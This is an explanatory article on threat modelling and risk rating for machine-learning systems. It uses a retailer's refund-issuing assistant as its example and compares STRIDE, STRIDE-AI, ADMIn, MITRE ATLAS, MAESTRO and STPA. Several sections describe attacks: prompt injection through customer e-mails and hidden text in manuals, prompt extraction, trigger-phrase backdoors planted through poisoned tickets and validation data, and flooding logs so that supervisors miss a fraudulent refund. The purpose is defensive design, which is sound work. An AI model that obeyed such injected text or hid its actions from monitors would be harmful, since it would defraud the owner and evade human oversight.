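# Threat modelling for machine-learning systems and how risk ratings are elicited

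## What are threat models and risk ratings for a machine-learning system?

Threat modelling is the structured search for what an adversary could do to a system. Engineers prefer to do it during design, when changes cost less. The result is a threat model, which describes the system, what an adversary could cause to go wrong with it, and what the engineers will do about it. In risk rating, someone judges how likely each threat is and how much harm it would do, and the team uses those judgements to decide what to fix first. Both practices come from conventional software. A machine-learning system's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, which brings new kinds of attack and makes threats harder to rate.

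Suppose an online retailer runs a customer-service assistant on a language model. The assistant reads customers' e-mails, looks up documents and issues refunds. Every few months, the retailer fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on past tickets. The retailer's assets (anything worth protecting) include the refund money, the personal details in the tickets, its instructions for the model, and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces).

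*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) defines a threat as any potential occurrence with an undesirable effect on a system's resources. A vulnerability is the characteristic that lets the threat occur, and an attack is what a malicious intruder does to exploit the vulnerability. For example, the possibility that a stranger collects a refund for goods he never bought is a threat. If the refund service does not check the order record, that is a vulnerability, and an e-mail that exploits it is an attack. The paper counts accidents as threats, but they are excluded when the concern is an adversary.

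Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, developed four questions that he says organise most modern threat modelling. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) explains why he insists on their exact wording. He prefers "What are we working on?" to "What are we building?" because it lets a team examine the part it is changing without reopening finished work. "What can go wrong?" avoids the word "threat" so that people without security training can answer and nobody argues over terminology. "What are we going to do about it?" leaves room for answers other than a repair. The fourth question, "Did we do a good job?", is the hardest.

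### What are we working on?

Most teams draw the system as a data flow diagram. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues describe its symbols in *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article: circles for processes (running programs), parallel lines for data stores, rectangles for outside parties, and arrows for data flows. For security work, they add a dotted line, called a trust boundary, wherever data or control passes between parties that trust each other to different degrees. They call these boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram.

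The five outside parties in the retailer's diagram are customers, support staff, manufacturers of the goods, the supplier of the pre-trained model, and a payment company. The five processes are a mail gateway, the assistant, a refund service, a fine-tuning job, and a staff console. The four data stores hold documents, past tickets, model weights, and a log.

A customer's e-mail enters at the gateway, where a small classifier filters out suspected fraud. E-mails that pass go to the assistant, which builds a prompt from the retailer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the e-mail and passages from the document store, then runs the model on it. If the output calls for a refund, the assistant sends the order number and amount to the refund service, which instructs the payment company and writes to the log. The reply leaves through the gateway, and a copy of the exchange goes into the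 ticket archive. Later, the fine-tuning job reads the archive, trains the supplier's model on it and stores the new weights. Staff use the console to load manuals sent by manufacturers and to read the log. Without the console, the diagram would contain a log that nobody reads, which Hernan and colleagues treat as a sign that the modeller has left something out.

Trust boundaries separate the retailer from the customers, the manufacturers, the model supplier and the payment company. Another separates the retailer's assistant from its refund service, because letting a language model's output trigger refunds unchecked would be risky. Whether to treat staff as trusted is a judgement call, since some attackers are insiders.

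After crossing the first boundary, the customer's text enters the prompt within seconds and reaches the weights some months later through the archive.

### What can go wrong?

STRIDE is a checklist of six threat types for working through such a diagram. Kohnfelder and Garg introduced it in 1999 in an internal Microsoft journal and recommended it to every product team; according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, the paper was not public for more than a decade. By the time of Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft*, the company's method consisted of data flow diagrams plus a pass through STRIDE for each element. Hernan and colleagues pair each type of threat with the security property that guards against it:

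| Threat | Property at stake | On the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A fraudster writes in another customer's name |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters a manual in the document store |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer denies having asked for a refund, and the log cannot settle it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A reply contains another customer's address |
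| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of long e-mails keeps real customers waiting |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A customer obtains a refund that only a manager may approve |

In the scheme of Hernan and colleagues, the types of threat that apply depend on the element. A process is open to all six types. A flow or a store is open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and an outside party is open to spoofing and repudiation. The retailer's five processes alone therefore yield thirty questions.

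STRIDE's categories overlap. In *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE*, a Microsoft engineer concedes that STRIDE is not a rigorous classification, since a successful elevation of privilege may result in tampering. The overlap hardly matters when finding threats, but it matters more when counting them afterwards, because two people can put the same threat in different categories.

Kohnfelder and Garg had Windows and Office in mind. The standard vocabulary for attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning is the current taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the kind of system, the stage at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

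In data poisoning, an adversary controls part of the training data, which for the assistant would mean adding tickets to the ticket archive. A fraudster could send many tickets about complaints that deserve a refund, all containing the same odd phrase, in the hope that the next version of the model will link the phrase with paying out. Vassilev and colleagues call such a planted trigger a backdoor. Because the fraudster writes only the customer's half of each ticket and not the answers that the model learns to give, the attack resembles what they call clean-label poisoning, which is more realistic but typically needs more poisoned examples. They also report that attackers sent millions of messages to Gmail in attempts to corrupt its spam filter, relying on the filter to keep learning from new mail.

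In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model's training untouched and modifies an input to the finished model so that it gives an output of the attacker's choosing. The change is often too slight for a person to notice. The retailer's fraud classifier is the obvious target. Much of the research literature finds these changes by mathematical optimisation, but real attackers can use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Among them, researchers found 100 adversarial examples that attackers had made by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring images. Anyone who rates the likelihood of evasion by the difficulty of the published methods would therefore rate it too low.

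Model extraction is an attempt to learn a model's architecture or parameters, usually by sending it queries. Researchers have recovered one layer of production language models this way. Attackers often extract a model so that they can use what they learn about its internals to prepare stronger attacks of other kinds.

Other attacks use the model to learn about its training data. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training set, and property inference estimates a fact about the whole set, such as the share of records with some sensitive attribute. Training data extraction makes a generative model reproduce pieces of the data it was trained on, which for the retailer could include names and addresses from old tickets. Extraction tends to succeed more often when the attacker already knows part of the text.

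Prompt injection exploits systems that combine untrusted input with a prompt written by a more trusted party. In a direct injection, the attacker is the system's user, such as a customer who emails the assistant that its refund limit no longer applies. A direct attack can also try to extract the prompt itself. Vassilev and colleagues report that a small fixed set of queries extracted more than 60% of prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. An indirect injection comes from a third party who controls something the model will read, such as a manufacturer's manual containing hidden text. The distinction depends on who counts as the user. If the assistant's users are the support staff and customers are outsiders, the same customer email is an indirect injection.

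Prompt injection does not fit under any single letter of STRIDE, because an attacker could use one hidden line in a manual to disclose an address, obtain a refund or stop the assistant from using the refund service. Roughly speaking, STRIDE lists the effects of attacks and the NIST taxonomy lists the means, and variants of STRIDE for machine learning try to combine the two. The NIST taxonomy also includes misuse enablement, an aim specific to generative systems, in which the attacker gets round the owner's restrictions to produce output that could harm others.

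### Why a learned system is harder to analyse

An engineer who finds a missing access check in ordinary software can add it and test that it works. If a certain phrasing gets an AI assistant to grant refunds, she has no single line of code to correct, because the behaviour is spread over the model's weights. The behaviour is also probabilistic, so the same e-mail may fail one day and succeed the next. Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind found in cryptography. They also note that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work, and a new attack can defeat these.

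The second difficulty is that a language model receives data and instructions through one channel, the prompt. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. An arrow labelled "product manual" on the diagram may therefore carry commands. Filters offer only partial protection, so Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing the system on the assumption that the model will sometimes produce malicious output. The retailer's internal boundary in front of the refund service is an example of this design.

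Much of the assistant's behaviour originates with the model's supplier, which the retailer's diagram shows as a single rectangle. The retailer did not train the original model and cannot inspect its weights for hidden behaviour the way it could often audit open-source code. Researchers have shown that a backdoor in a pre-trained model can survive a customer's fine-tuning and even additional safety training.

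### What are we going to do about it?

Shostack lists four responses to a threat: mitigate it, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. The retailer could cap the refunds the assistant may issue on its own, remove the refund tool, accept some losses, or insure against them. No team can deal with every threat at once, so it needs some idea of how serious each one is.

Here the notion of risk comes in. NIST, in its glossary entry *risk*, defines it as a measure of how far a potential event threatens an entity, and typically as a function of the adverse impact and the likelihood of occurrence. The definition does not fix which function. The simplest is multiplication, which gives an expected loss:

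risk = likelihood × impact

Suppose the retailer expects 200 small refund frauds a year at $50 each, and a 1% yearly chance of a leak from the ticket archive that would cost $1 million. Both risks have an expected cost of $10,000 a year, but a retailer that could not survive losing $1 million should not treat them alike. This is one reason to record likelihood and impact separately as well as their product. Few teams have figures like these, and many instead choose a word or a score from a scale.

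Likelihood has two parts, the chance that somebody tries an attack and the chance that it works. For a probabilistic system, a tester can estimate the second by running the same attack a few hundred times, but this doesn't measure how many people will try it. A rating also doesn't determine what level of risk is acceptable. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a level because it depends on the organisation and the use.

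### Did we do a good job?

Shostack's fourth question began as a largely mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram, found some threats, and filed and fixed them. He later widened it to whether the work was effective and efficient, and he suggests asking participants if they would do it again. The standard in the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement by a group of practitioners, is only "a good enough job" (*What is threat modeling?*). A team can pass all of these checks and still miss the threat that matters. Hernan and colleagues said in 2006 that there was no well-established way to measure a threat model's quality.

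Suppose five engineers spend an afternoon looking for threats to the assistant. If they never think of the manufacturers' manuals as a way to attack it, nobody rates that threat. Finding it depends on how well they search, and careful rating can't make up for missing it.

Suppose instead that they do list the manuals, but two of them rate the risk low, two medium and one critical. The problem is then poor agreement between raters, because the retailer's priorities would depend on whom it asked.

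If five raters all rate a threat "low" and the attack comes a month later, they may have been wrong, but one event can't settle the question because unlikely things do happen. Checking whether a rater is right requires many judgements. For instance, the threats to which she gave a one-in-ten chance should come about roughly one time in ten. This match between stated confidence and outcomes is called calibration. It is hard to check in security because a team that blocks a threat never learns how likely it was, and some successful attacks go unnoticed.

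## How do the structured methods work on a machine-learning system?

The structured methods differ mostly in whether the modeller starts with a diagram of the system, a list of its assets, a catalogue of known attacks, an attacker's goal, or a loss the owner wants to avoid. The starting point determines which questions she must ask and which she will ask only if she thinks of them.

### STRIDE, element by element

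To apply STRIDE per element, a modeller goes through the finished data flow diagram symbol by symbol, asks about the threat types that apply to each kind of symbol, and writes down whatever seems possible. The result is a list of threats, each attached to a place in the system. The retailer's diagram produces thirty questions for the processes, twelve for the data stores, ten for the outside parties, and fifty-four for the flows, of which there are about eighteen. A team with four hours would have a little over two minutes for each of the 106 questions.

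A shorter variant, STRIDE per interaction, covers only the flows that cross a trust boundary. If the retailer trusts its own staff, its system has six such flows: the customer's e-mail, the reply, the manuals, the supplier's model, the refund request and the payment instruction. Jaal and Bahsi (2025), in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, consider the shorter variant better suited to large systems and the full one to small and medium ones. They applied the full version to a system that monitors patients at home and sends the readings to a medical institution. Four of its ten processes and nine of its twenty-five flows belong to the machine-learning part.

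Much of their effort went into choosing symbols, because an element's symbol determines which threats the modeller asks about. Some earlier researchers had drawn the model as an outside party. Only spoofing and repudiation apply to outside parties, so the procedure would not prompt a modeller to ask whether someone could alter or steal the model. Jaal and Bahsi draw the registry of trained models as a data store because it answers requests and does not normally start connections. The retailer's diagram follows the same pattern, with the weights as a store and the assistant that runs them as a process. The supplier's original model has no symbol of its own, so only the arrow from the supplier to the fine-tuning job prompts the modeller to ask whether someone tampered with it on the way.

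One of their rules would wrongly exclude the retailer's ticket archive. They leave out any element that has no contact with something across a trust boundary, because they assume it sits in a trusted zone. The archive receives its contents from inside the retailer's network and passes them to the fine-tuning job, which is also inside. But customers wrote much of the text, and a fraudster could use it to plant a backdoor. The modeller needs to consider who wrote the data as well as where it is now, which she could do by drawing another trust boundary in front of the fine-tuning job.

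STRIDE works best on the ordinary software around the model. Suppose the refund service accepts any well-formed request from the internal network. When the modeller asks about spoofing at that process, she has to consider who else could pose as the assistant. A dishonest employee, or malware on a staff laptop, could send order numbers straight to the refund service, and no improvement to the model would stop it. A modeller using a method that focuses on machine learning can easily miss this threat, because the refund service has no learned component.

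Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, a reference for security design reviews, warns that neglecting traditional threats helps enable attacks specific to machine learning. Jaal and Bahsi give the example of model extraction, in which the attacker may first need a conventional attack to get around a limit on the number of queries. An attacker who can break into the system where the model is stored can simply take the model file.

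*TRACE* (Beyer, 2026), which proposes a rival method, describes several weaknesses in STRIDE. The list of threats becomes unmanageable on larger diagrams, the quality of the list depends on the quality of the diagram, and STRIDE has no way of its own to rank threats. Beyer also notes that STRIDE omits people who do harm with permissions they properly hold. For example, a support manager who approves refunds for her friends has not spoofed anyone or gained any privilege.

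### Failure modes and STRIDE-AI

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) comes from safety engineering. It began in the military, and aerospace and car manufacturers later took it up. The analyst lists the parts of a product or process, what each part is for, the ways it could fail (its failure modes), and the causes and effects of each failure. In the classic version she then scores every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs, and for how hard it is to detect. The product is the risk priority number:

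risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Suppose the retailer's assistant occasionally includes another customer's address in a reply. The team scores this 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 9 for detection, since nobody reads most replies, and multiplies the scores to get 216. Slow replies on busy days score 4, 6 and 2, for a total of 48. The address leak ranks higher although it happens less often, largely because of its detection score, which the simpler product of likelihood and impact leaves out.

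FMEA was developed for parts that wear out, for which a manufacturer may have failure records. Failures caused by an attacker do not occur at a steady rate. Once an attacker finds an input that makes the assistant disclose addresses, a failure that occurred twice a year may occur every hour.

Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, apply FMEA before STRIDE. They call the combination STRIDE-AI and first presented it at a conference in 2021. The modeller lists the assets produced or used at each stage of the model's life cycle, from requirements and data collection through training, tuning and deployment to maintenance. These assets include data, models, software tools, people and processes.

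The people responsible for each group of assets then write down what each asset is for. Others work out which functions depend on other assets and how each asset could fail. Mauri and Damiani's prompts for this include what the asset must not do, what has gone wrong with it before, and how someone could misuse it. In the last step, security analysts decide which security property each failure would violate, then identify the STRIDE threat paired with that property.

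Because the usual definitions of those properties fit conventional software, Mauri and Damiani wrote new ones. Their most exact definition is of confidentiality for training data. It compares a model F, trained on a data set f, with a second model F′, trained on f − {e} + {r}, where a random entry r replaces one entry e. The data set is confidential if, for every entry e, someone who observes F can infer the same about e as someone who observes F′.

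For the retailer, e might be a ticket containing a customer's address. The archive fails the test if the assistant can complete the address after training on that ticket, but cannot when another ticket replaces it. The retailer could hardly retrain a language model once for every ticket, but the definition is still useful because it separates what the model memorised from what it could have predicted without seeing the ticket.

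Here are four lines from a STRIDE-AI analysis of the assistant:

| Asset | Possible failure | Property violated | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tickets | Planted tickets link an odd phrase with refunds | Integrity | Tampering |
| Past tickets | The model repeats an address from a ticket | Confidentiality | Information disclosure |
| Supplier's model | The file comes from somebody else | Authenticity | Spoofing |
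| Validation tickets | The same planted phrase appears among them | Integrity | Tampering |

STRIDE would probably miss the last line. Suppose the retailer holds back a tenth of its past tickets to test each new version of the model. The data flow diagram has no separate symbol for these validation tickets, so a modeller who works through it symbol by symbol won't consider them. If a fraudster has been sending tickets containing his odd phrase for months, some of them will be in the held-back tenth. A new version that pays out on the phrase will then score well, because the validation tickets with that phrase also ended in refunds. Mauri and Damiani add that some training jobs stop when the error on the validation data rises, so changing a single validation item may be enough to end training early.

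Mauri and Damiani's own case is a system that predicts equipment failures for a large European solar company. Sensors at the power stations send readings to a data logger, and the company forwards them to a separate platform that trains the model. For the stream of training data, they chose to protect integrity and authenticity, so the threats were tampering and spoofing. They then drew a small tree of the ways to tamper, in which an attacker could inject false readings or flip the labels on genuine ones. They ruled out false readings because the data loggers sign every reading. They kept label flipping because the company adds the labels after the loggers have signed. The retailer has a similar gap, because verifying which address a customer's e-mail came from does not verify the outcome that somebody later records on the ticket.

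Mauri and Damiani rated these threats with DREAD, an older scheme that scores each threat on five scales. They concede that it can give inconsistent results and recommend it only for a quick preliminary assessment. They also suggest that a threat's severity should be rated no lower than the severity score from the failure analysis that led to it, so that the safety engineers and the security analysts do not contradict each other.

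Jaal and Bahsi find the link between the diagram and the threats in STRIDE-AI unclear, and they consider FMEA complex for security staff who do not know safety engineering. The asset list also relies on the modeller being able to see the assets. The retailer can list its tickets, its fine-tuned weights and the supplier's training data, but it cannot say much about how the supplier's data might fail.

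*STRIDE-AI* is also the name of a different framework by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026). It has six phases, which run from scoping and asset discovery through threat modelling to penetration testing and a report, and each threat is scored as likelihood times impact. It does not include failure analysis. The threat modelling phase gives every letter of STRIDE a new meaning. For example, elevation of privilege becomes getting round a model's safety training, and repudiation becomes the loss of any record that links an output to its source.

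Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried the framework on a test chatbot that, like the retailer's assistant, took customers' e-mails into its prompt. They used it to identify instructions hidden in those e-mails as a likely threat. Attacks succeeded 80% of the time at first, and 15% of the time after they stripped markup from retrieved text and marked e-mails as separate from instructions. The drop is good evidence for those two defences but weaker evidence for the framework, because most people who know the field would have listed prompt injection through e-mail without it.

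### Methods that start from a catalogue of attacks

Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss (2024) argue in *ADMIn* that an organisation that buys most of its AI may find a list of attacks easier to work from than a list of assets. They add that researchers on adversarial machine learning already publish their findings attack by attack. ADMIn, the name of their method, stands for attacks on dataset, model and input.

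The modeller starts with a ready-made diagram and a catalogue of nine kinds of attack. The diagram shows how developers build AI software, with ten processes in three phases: data processing, model development and deployment. According to the catalogue, attackers can steal or poison the dataset. They can also alter the model, copy it, or query it until they have learned the rules it enforces. The attacks on inputs are prompt injection, evasion, denial of service, and interception of data on its way in or out. The modeller deletes the processes that her system does not have, adds any that the diagram lacks, and checks the resulting diagram against the catalogue. She can also relate each attack to a STRIDE category.

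The retailer would have to use the adding step, because the standard diagram has no process in which the software looks up documents while it answers. A modeller who forgets to add one may consider prompt injection only in the customer's e-mail and not in a manufacturer's manual. But the standard diagram already has a full set of development stages, including the validation data that the retailer's own diagram left out.

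Kumar and colleagues tried ADMIn with the developers of two real systems. One is an app that identifies New Zealand's plants and animals from photographs. Its code and data are public, so model theft did not count as a threat, but poisoning did because the training photographs come from a public repository that an attacker might compromise. The other system detects potholes and similar road faults. Its developers ruled out interception of data because they trusted their cloud provider's security. That may have been reasonable, but it shows how much the final list of threats depends on the participants' existing beliefs.

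STRIDE's categories also overlap in these methods. Kumar and colleagues class evasion as spoofing and poisoning as both spoofing and tampering, while Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz class poisoning only as tampering.

*Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework* (Gülen, Tuna and colleagues, 2024), from Ericsson's research laboratories, presents a method with a narrower purpose. It is designed for future 6G mobile networks, whose operators would offer AI to customers as a service. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and applies it to a small firm's software. The modeller draws a data flow diagram and sorts its contents into four asset groups: data, model, environment and process. For each group, she consults a ready-made list of threats, arranged by STRIDE, with suggested defences. The lists include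 model poisoning, evasion and extraction but not prompt injection, so they are less useful for a system like the retailer's.

In both of these methods, a person looks up the threats. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool called ThreatFinderAI that automates this step. The user first names the asset and the security property that matter most, then draws the system in a browser using 72 symbols for AI assets, such as training data or prompts. Each symbol has a machine-readable label, so the tool can extract a list of assets from the drawing and search for threats to them in three published collections: one from ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency), one from OWASP (a non-profit organisation for software security), and MITRE ATLAS. The user discards the threats that do not apply, and the tool suggests defences for the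 rest.

Von der Assen and colleagues call their collection of threats an attack graph, but it is closer to a database in which each threat is linked to the assets and life-cycle stages it concerns. In most security writing, an attack graph shows how an intruder could move from one weakness to the next to reach a target. The retailer could use their graph to find that past tickets are open to poisoning, but it would not show how a poisoned ticket, a fine-tuning run and a later e-mail can together produce a fraudulent refund.

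One test of the tool involved a law firm that was considering a language model to draft objection letters. The drawing yielded ten assets, and the firm's concern for confidentiality reduced these to four. The tool proposed six threats to the most important asset, customer information. The user removed three that arise only during model development. One of the remaining three, theft from the existing customer database, was a risk the firm already ran, so the analysis continued with the other two: leaks through the prompt, and sensitive or copyrighted material in the output.

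ThreatFinderAI can also use expert estimates to project financial losses. For each kind of loss, the expert gives a lowest and highest cost per event, a lowest and highest number of events, and a level of confidence in each range. The tool fits a log-normal distribution to the costs, which allows for a few very large losses, and a Poisson distribution to the number of events. It draws from both 100,000 times and reports the total loss at the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles, labelled optimistic, expected and pessimistic.

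The law firm's results call for some caution. The estimate, given with 95% confidence, was at most one legal dispute in ten years, at a cost of 200,000 to 300,000 Swiss francs. The pessimistic figure was 582,141 francs, so the simulation gave about a one-in-five chance of a loss almost twice the top of the estimate. This is probably because a Poisson distribution has no upper limit, so "at most one" became an average that leaves a substantial chance of two disputes. Von der Assen and colleagues say that nobody can prove such estimates correct because data on AI risks is lacking. A user could at least check that the output matches what the expert meant.

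### Attack trees and MITRE ATLAS

A catalogue lists attacks one at a time, whereas most real attacks take several steps. An attack tree shows how the steps combine. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it into sub-goals, marking whether the attacker needs all of them or just one. She continues until she reaches actions simple enough to judge. *Threat Modeling AI/ML With the Attack Tree* (Hoseini, Suutala and colleagues, 2024) applies the technique to machine learning, and the tampering tree in Mauri and Damiani's solar case is a small example.

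For the goal of getting a refund that is not due, the retailer's tree might have three alternatives, each with its own requirements:

- Persuade the assistant
  - get an e-mail past the fraud classifier
  - word it so that the model calls for a refund
- Use a backdoor
  - get enough tickets with the trigger phrase into the archive
  - send the phrase after the next fine-tuning
- Go round the model
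  - get onto the internal network
  - pass for the assistant at the refund service

If the analyst can put a probability on each action, and the actions are independent, she can work upwards. Requirements multiply. For alternatives, she multiplies the chances that each one fails and subtracts the result from 1:

P(all of A, B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(any of A, B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

Suppose half of fraudulent e-mails pass the classifier and a tenth of those succeed against the model. A single e-mail has a 5% chance of success. If the other two routes have a 1% chance each, an attacker who tries each of the three routes once succeeds about 6.9% of the time.

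The 5% figure applies to a single e-mail. An attacker can send twenty as easily as one, and if each has an independent 5% chance, at least one succeeds 64% of the time. The figure also assumes that passing the classifier and persuading the model are independent, which is doubtful. A message mild enough to pass the classifier may be too mild to persuade the model, in which case the true chance for one e-mail is below 5%. Analysts can also write costs on the tree instead of probabilities. They add the costs of required steps and choose the cheapest alternative, since a sensible attacker would do the same.

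Beyer describes attack trees as a tool for depth, since the analyst must already have a goal to put at the top. The tree above does not cover leaked addresses, and extending it would not add them. Modellers therefore often run STRIDE or another method first and draw trees only for the worst threats.

To fill in the lower branches of a tree, an analyst needs to know what attackers can do. MITRE ATLAS is the best-known library of attacks on machine-learning systems. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, modelled it on ATT&CK, its older library of attacks on conventional systems. ATLAS lists tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage of an operation, such as reconnaissance or first access, and the techniques that serve each one. It also includes possible defences and case studies. An analyst can go through the tactics to build a plausible attack on her own system. For example,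 a fraudster preparing to attack the retailer might begin with reconnaissance, reading the engineering team's blog to find the name of the model it uses.

ATLAS has grown quickly. In 2022, Tidjon and Khomh's *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* found only 15 of its 89 attack scenarios in ATLAS and took most of the others from a public database of AI incidents. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in version 5.0.0, from September 2025. According to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, version 5.1.0 had 84 techniques and 42 case studies two months later. EC-Council, a training organisation, has since counted 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies.

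Any such count soon goes out of date, because MITRE now publishes updates every month. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project with banks, technology companies and other firms helped add or revise material on language models and agents, including more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. A threat model that cites ATLAS should therefore name the version.

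Since September 2025, ATLAS has also graded each technique by the evidence behind it. The lowest grade, "feasible", means the technique has worked in a research setting. Higher grades require a demonstration on a realistic system or use in a real attack. Someone rating likelihood can use the grade to distinguish a laboratory result from an established criminal practice, but not to work out how often criminals use the technique or whether they would bother to use it on a retailer.

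ATLAS catalogues threats but has no procedure for analysing a particular system. Beyer makes the same point about ATT&CK, which describes how known adversaries behave but cannot identify what an organisation's own system must protect. ATLAS is most useful as a supplement, which is how ThreatFinderAI uses it.

### Methods for agents

Most of these methods treat a model as something that takes an input and returns an output. An agent also plans and calls tools, and it may keep notes between tasks or give instructions to other agents. A bad output can become the input to the next step. In 2025, two industry bodies published threat modelling guidance for agents.

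The Cloud Security Alliance, an association of technology companies and security specialists, published MAESTRO. The modeller divides the system into seven layers:

1. the underlying models
2. the data and the means of retrieving it
3. the agent framework, meaning the code that plans and calls tools
4. the infrastructure on which everything runs
5. evaluation and monitoring
6. security and compliance, which cuts across the other layers
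7. the surrounding ecosystem of users, applications and other agents

The analyst goes through the threats listed for each layer, then looks for threats that move between layers. She then rates the threats by likelihood and impact and plans the defences.

The search across layers adds the most to a simple checklist. Suppose a manufacturer's manual, part of the data layer, contains hidden text. The text makes the assistant request a refund through the agent framework and write dozens of harmless log entries, so that monitoring staff overlook the one that matters. A modeller who examined each layer alone might rate all three problems as moderate and miss how effective they are in combination.

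OWASP's guide to agentic threats and mitigations describes fifteen threats and provides six questions to narrow them down: whether the agent chooses its own steps, whether it relies on stored memory, whether it acts through tools, whether the system depends on authentication, whether it needs people to take part, and whether it consists of several agents. Each "yes" points the modeller to a group of threats.

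The retailer's assistant uses a tool, the refund service, so the threats about tool misuse apply. It remembers nothing between e-mails except what it learns at the next fine-tuning. If the retailer later lets it keep notes on customers, "memory poisoning" joins the list. The guide also includes attacks on the people who supervise an agent. If staff must approve large refunds, fraudsters could send hundreds of borderline requests and wait for the staff to stop reading them carefully. No STRIDE category leads directly to that threat, although somebody might think of it under denial of service.

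### Starting from losses: STPA

Nancy Leveson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for safety-critical systems such as aircraft. STPA is based on the premise that accidents result from inadequate control and can happen even when every component works as designed. The analyst starts with a description of who controls what, and produces a set of scenarios that could lead to a loss and rules the system must obey to prevent them.

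She begins with the losses the owner wants to avoid. For the retailer, these include money paid out wrongly and the exposure of customers' details. She then works back from each loss to hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to it, such as a refund being approved when none is due.

She then draws the control structure, which looks a little like a data flow diagram, but its arrows show commands going down and feedback coming up. The retailer's managers set a refund policy. The assistant applies it and sends refund requests to the refund service, which instructs the payment company. The staff supervise this by reading the log.

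For each command, the analyst uses STPA's four categories to ask how it could be unsafe. The controller may fail to give the command when it is needed, give it when it does harm, or give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order. If the command lasts for some time, the controller may also stop it too soon or continue it too long. For refunds, examples of the first three are denying a refund to a customer who deserves one, paying a fraudster, and issuing a refund before the goods come back. The fourth does not apply because a refund is a single event.

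In the last step, she works out what could cause each unsafe command. A common cause is that the controller has a false picture of the thing it controls, because feedback is missing, late or wrong. In the retailer's control structure, the refund service writes to a log that only the staff read, so the assistant gets no feedback on whether a refund went through. If a customer writes that her money has not arrived, the assistant may send it again, and a fraudster can exploit this by falsely making the same claim.

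This is the threat that STPA brings out more readily than the other two methods. The fraudster uses his own name and a real order, alters no data, and does not need to trick the model into breaking its rules. A modeller using STRIDE examines the arrows on the diagram, but the problem here is a missing arrow. A modeller using STRIDE-AI looks for faults in the model and its data, and both may be sound. Once identified, the problem is simple to fix. The refund service can refuse to pay twice on the same order, or the assistant can look up the payment before it replies.

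STPA began as a safety method, so an analyst who follows it exactly may consider only accidental causes. William Young and Leveson adapted it for security as STPA-Sec, in which the analyst also considers how an adversary could cause each unsafe command. Neither version includes a score, which STPA's supporters regard as a strength because they doubt that anyone can estimate meaningful probabilities for complex software. A team with more scenarios than it can deal with still has to rank them some other way.

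Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues applied both STPA and FMEA to text-to-image models in *Beyond the ML Model* (2023). They examined how data was prepared, how the image model was combined with other models, and how the finished product was used. Many of the problems they found lay in the interactions between models, users and development teams. They were looking for social and ethical harms, so the study supports using these methods on machine-learning systems in general more than it supports using them against attackers.

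### The methods side by side

There is little evidence on how much effort the methods take. In the study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, seven members of a small firm's development team rated ThreatFinderAI best for effort, ahead of ADMIn and the AI-as-a-Service framework, neither of which has a tool. The team had read a report of the results but had not used the methods. The researchers had used them, and found that with ThreatFinderAI they had to redraw the system in its own symbols and then match the threats to the original diagram. The team also said that adoption would depend on templates, short training sessions and a connection to its existing work-tracking system.

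In the table below, the entries for effort are rough estimates from the steps that each method requires.

| Method | Starting point | Source of threats | Built-in rating | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE per element | Data flow diagram | Six threat types | None | Moderate; grows with the diagram |
| FMEA | Parts and their functions | The team's knowledge of failures | Severity × occurrence × detection | High |
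| STRIDE-AI (2021–22) | Assets by life-cycle stage | Failure modes, mapped to STRIDE | Failure severity, then DREAD | High; needs several kinds of specialist |
| STRIDE-AI (2026) | Scope, assets and data flows | STRIDE redefined for AI | Likelihood × impact | High; includes penetration testing |
| ADMIn | Standard diagram of AI development | Nine kinds of attack | None | Low to moderate |
| AI-as-a-Service framework | Data flow diagram and four asset groups | Threat lists arranged by STRIDE | None described by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues | Moderate |
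| ThreatFinderAI | Key asset and a labelled drawing | Search of three published collections | Simulated financial loss | Low once the drawing exists |
| Attack trees | One attacker's goal | The analyst's knowledge | Optional costs or probabilities | Low for one goal, high for many |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' tactics | Research, demonstrations and real cases | Evidence grade, not a risk rating | Low as a reference |
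| MAESTRO | Seven layers of an agent system | Threats within and between layers | Likelihood and impact | Moderate to high |
| OWASP's agentic guide | Six questions about the agent | Fifteen threats | None | Low |
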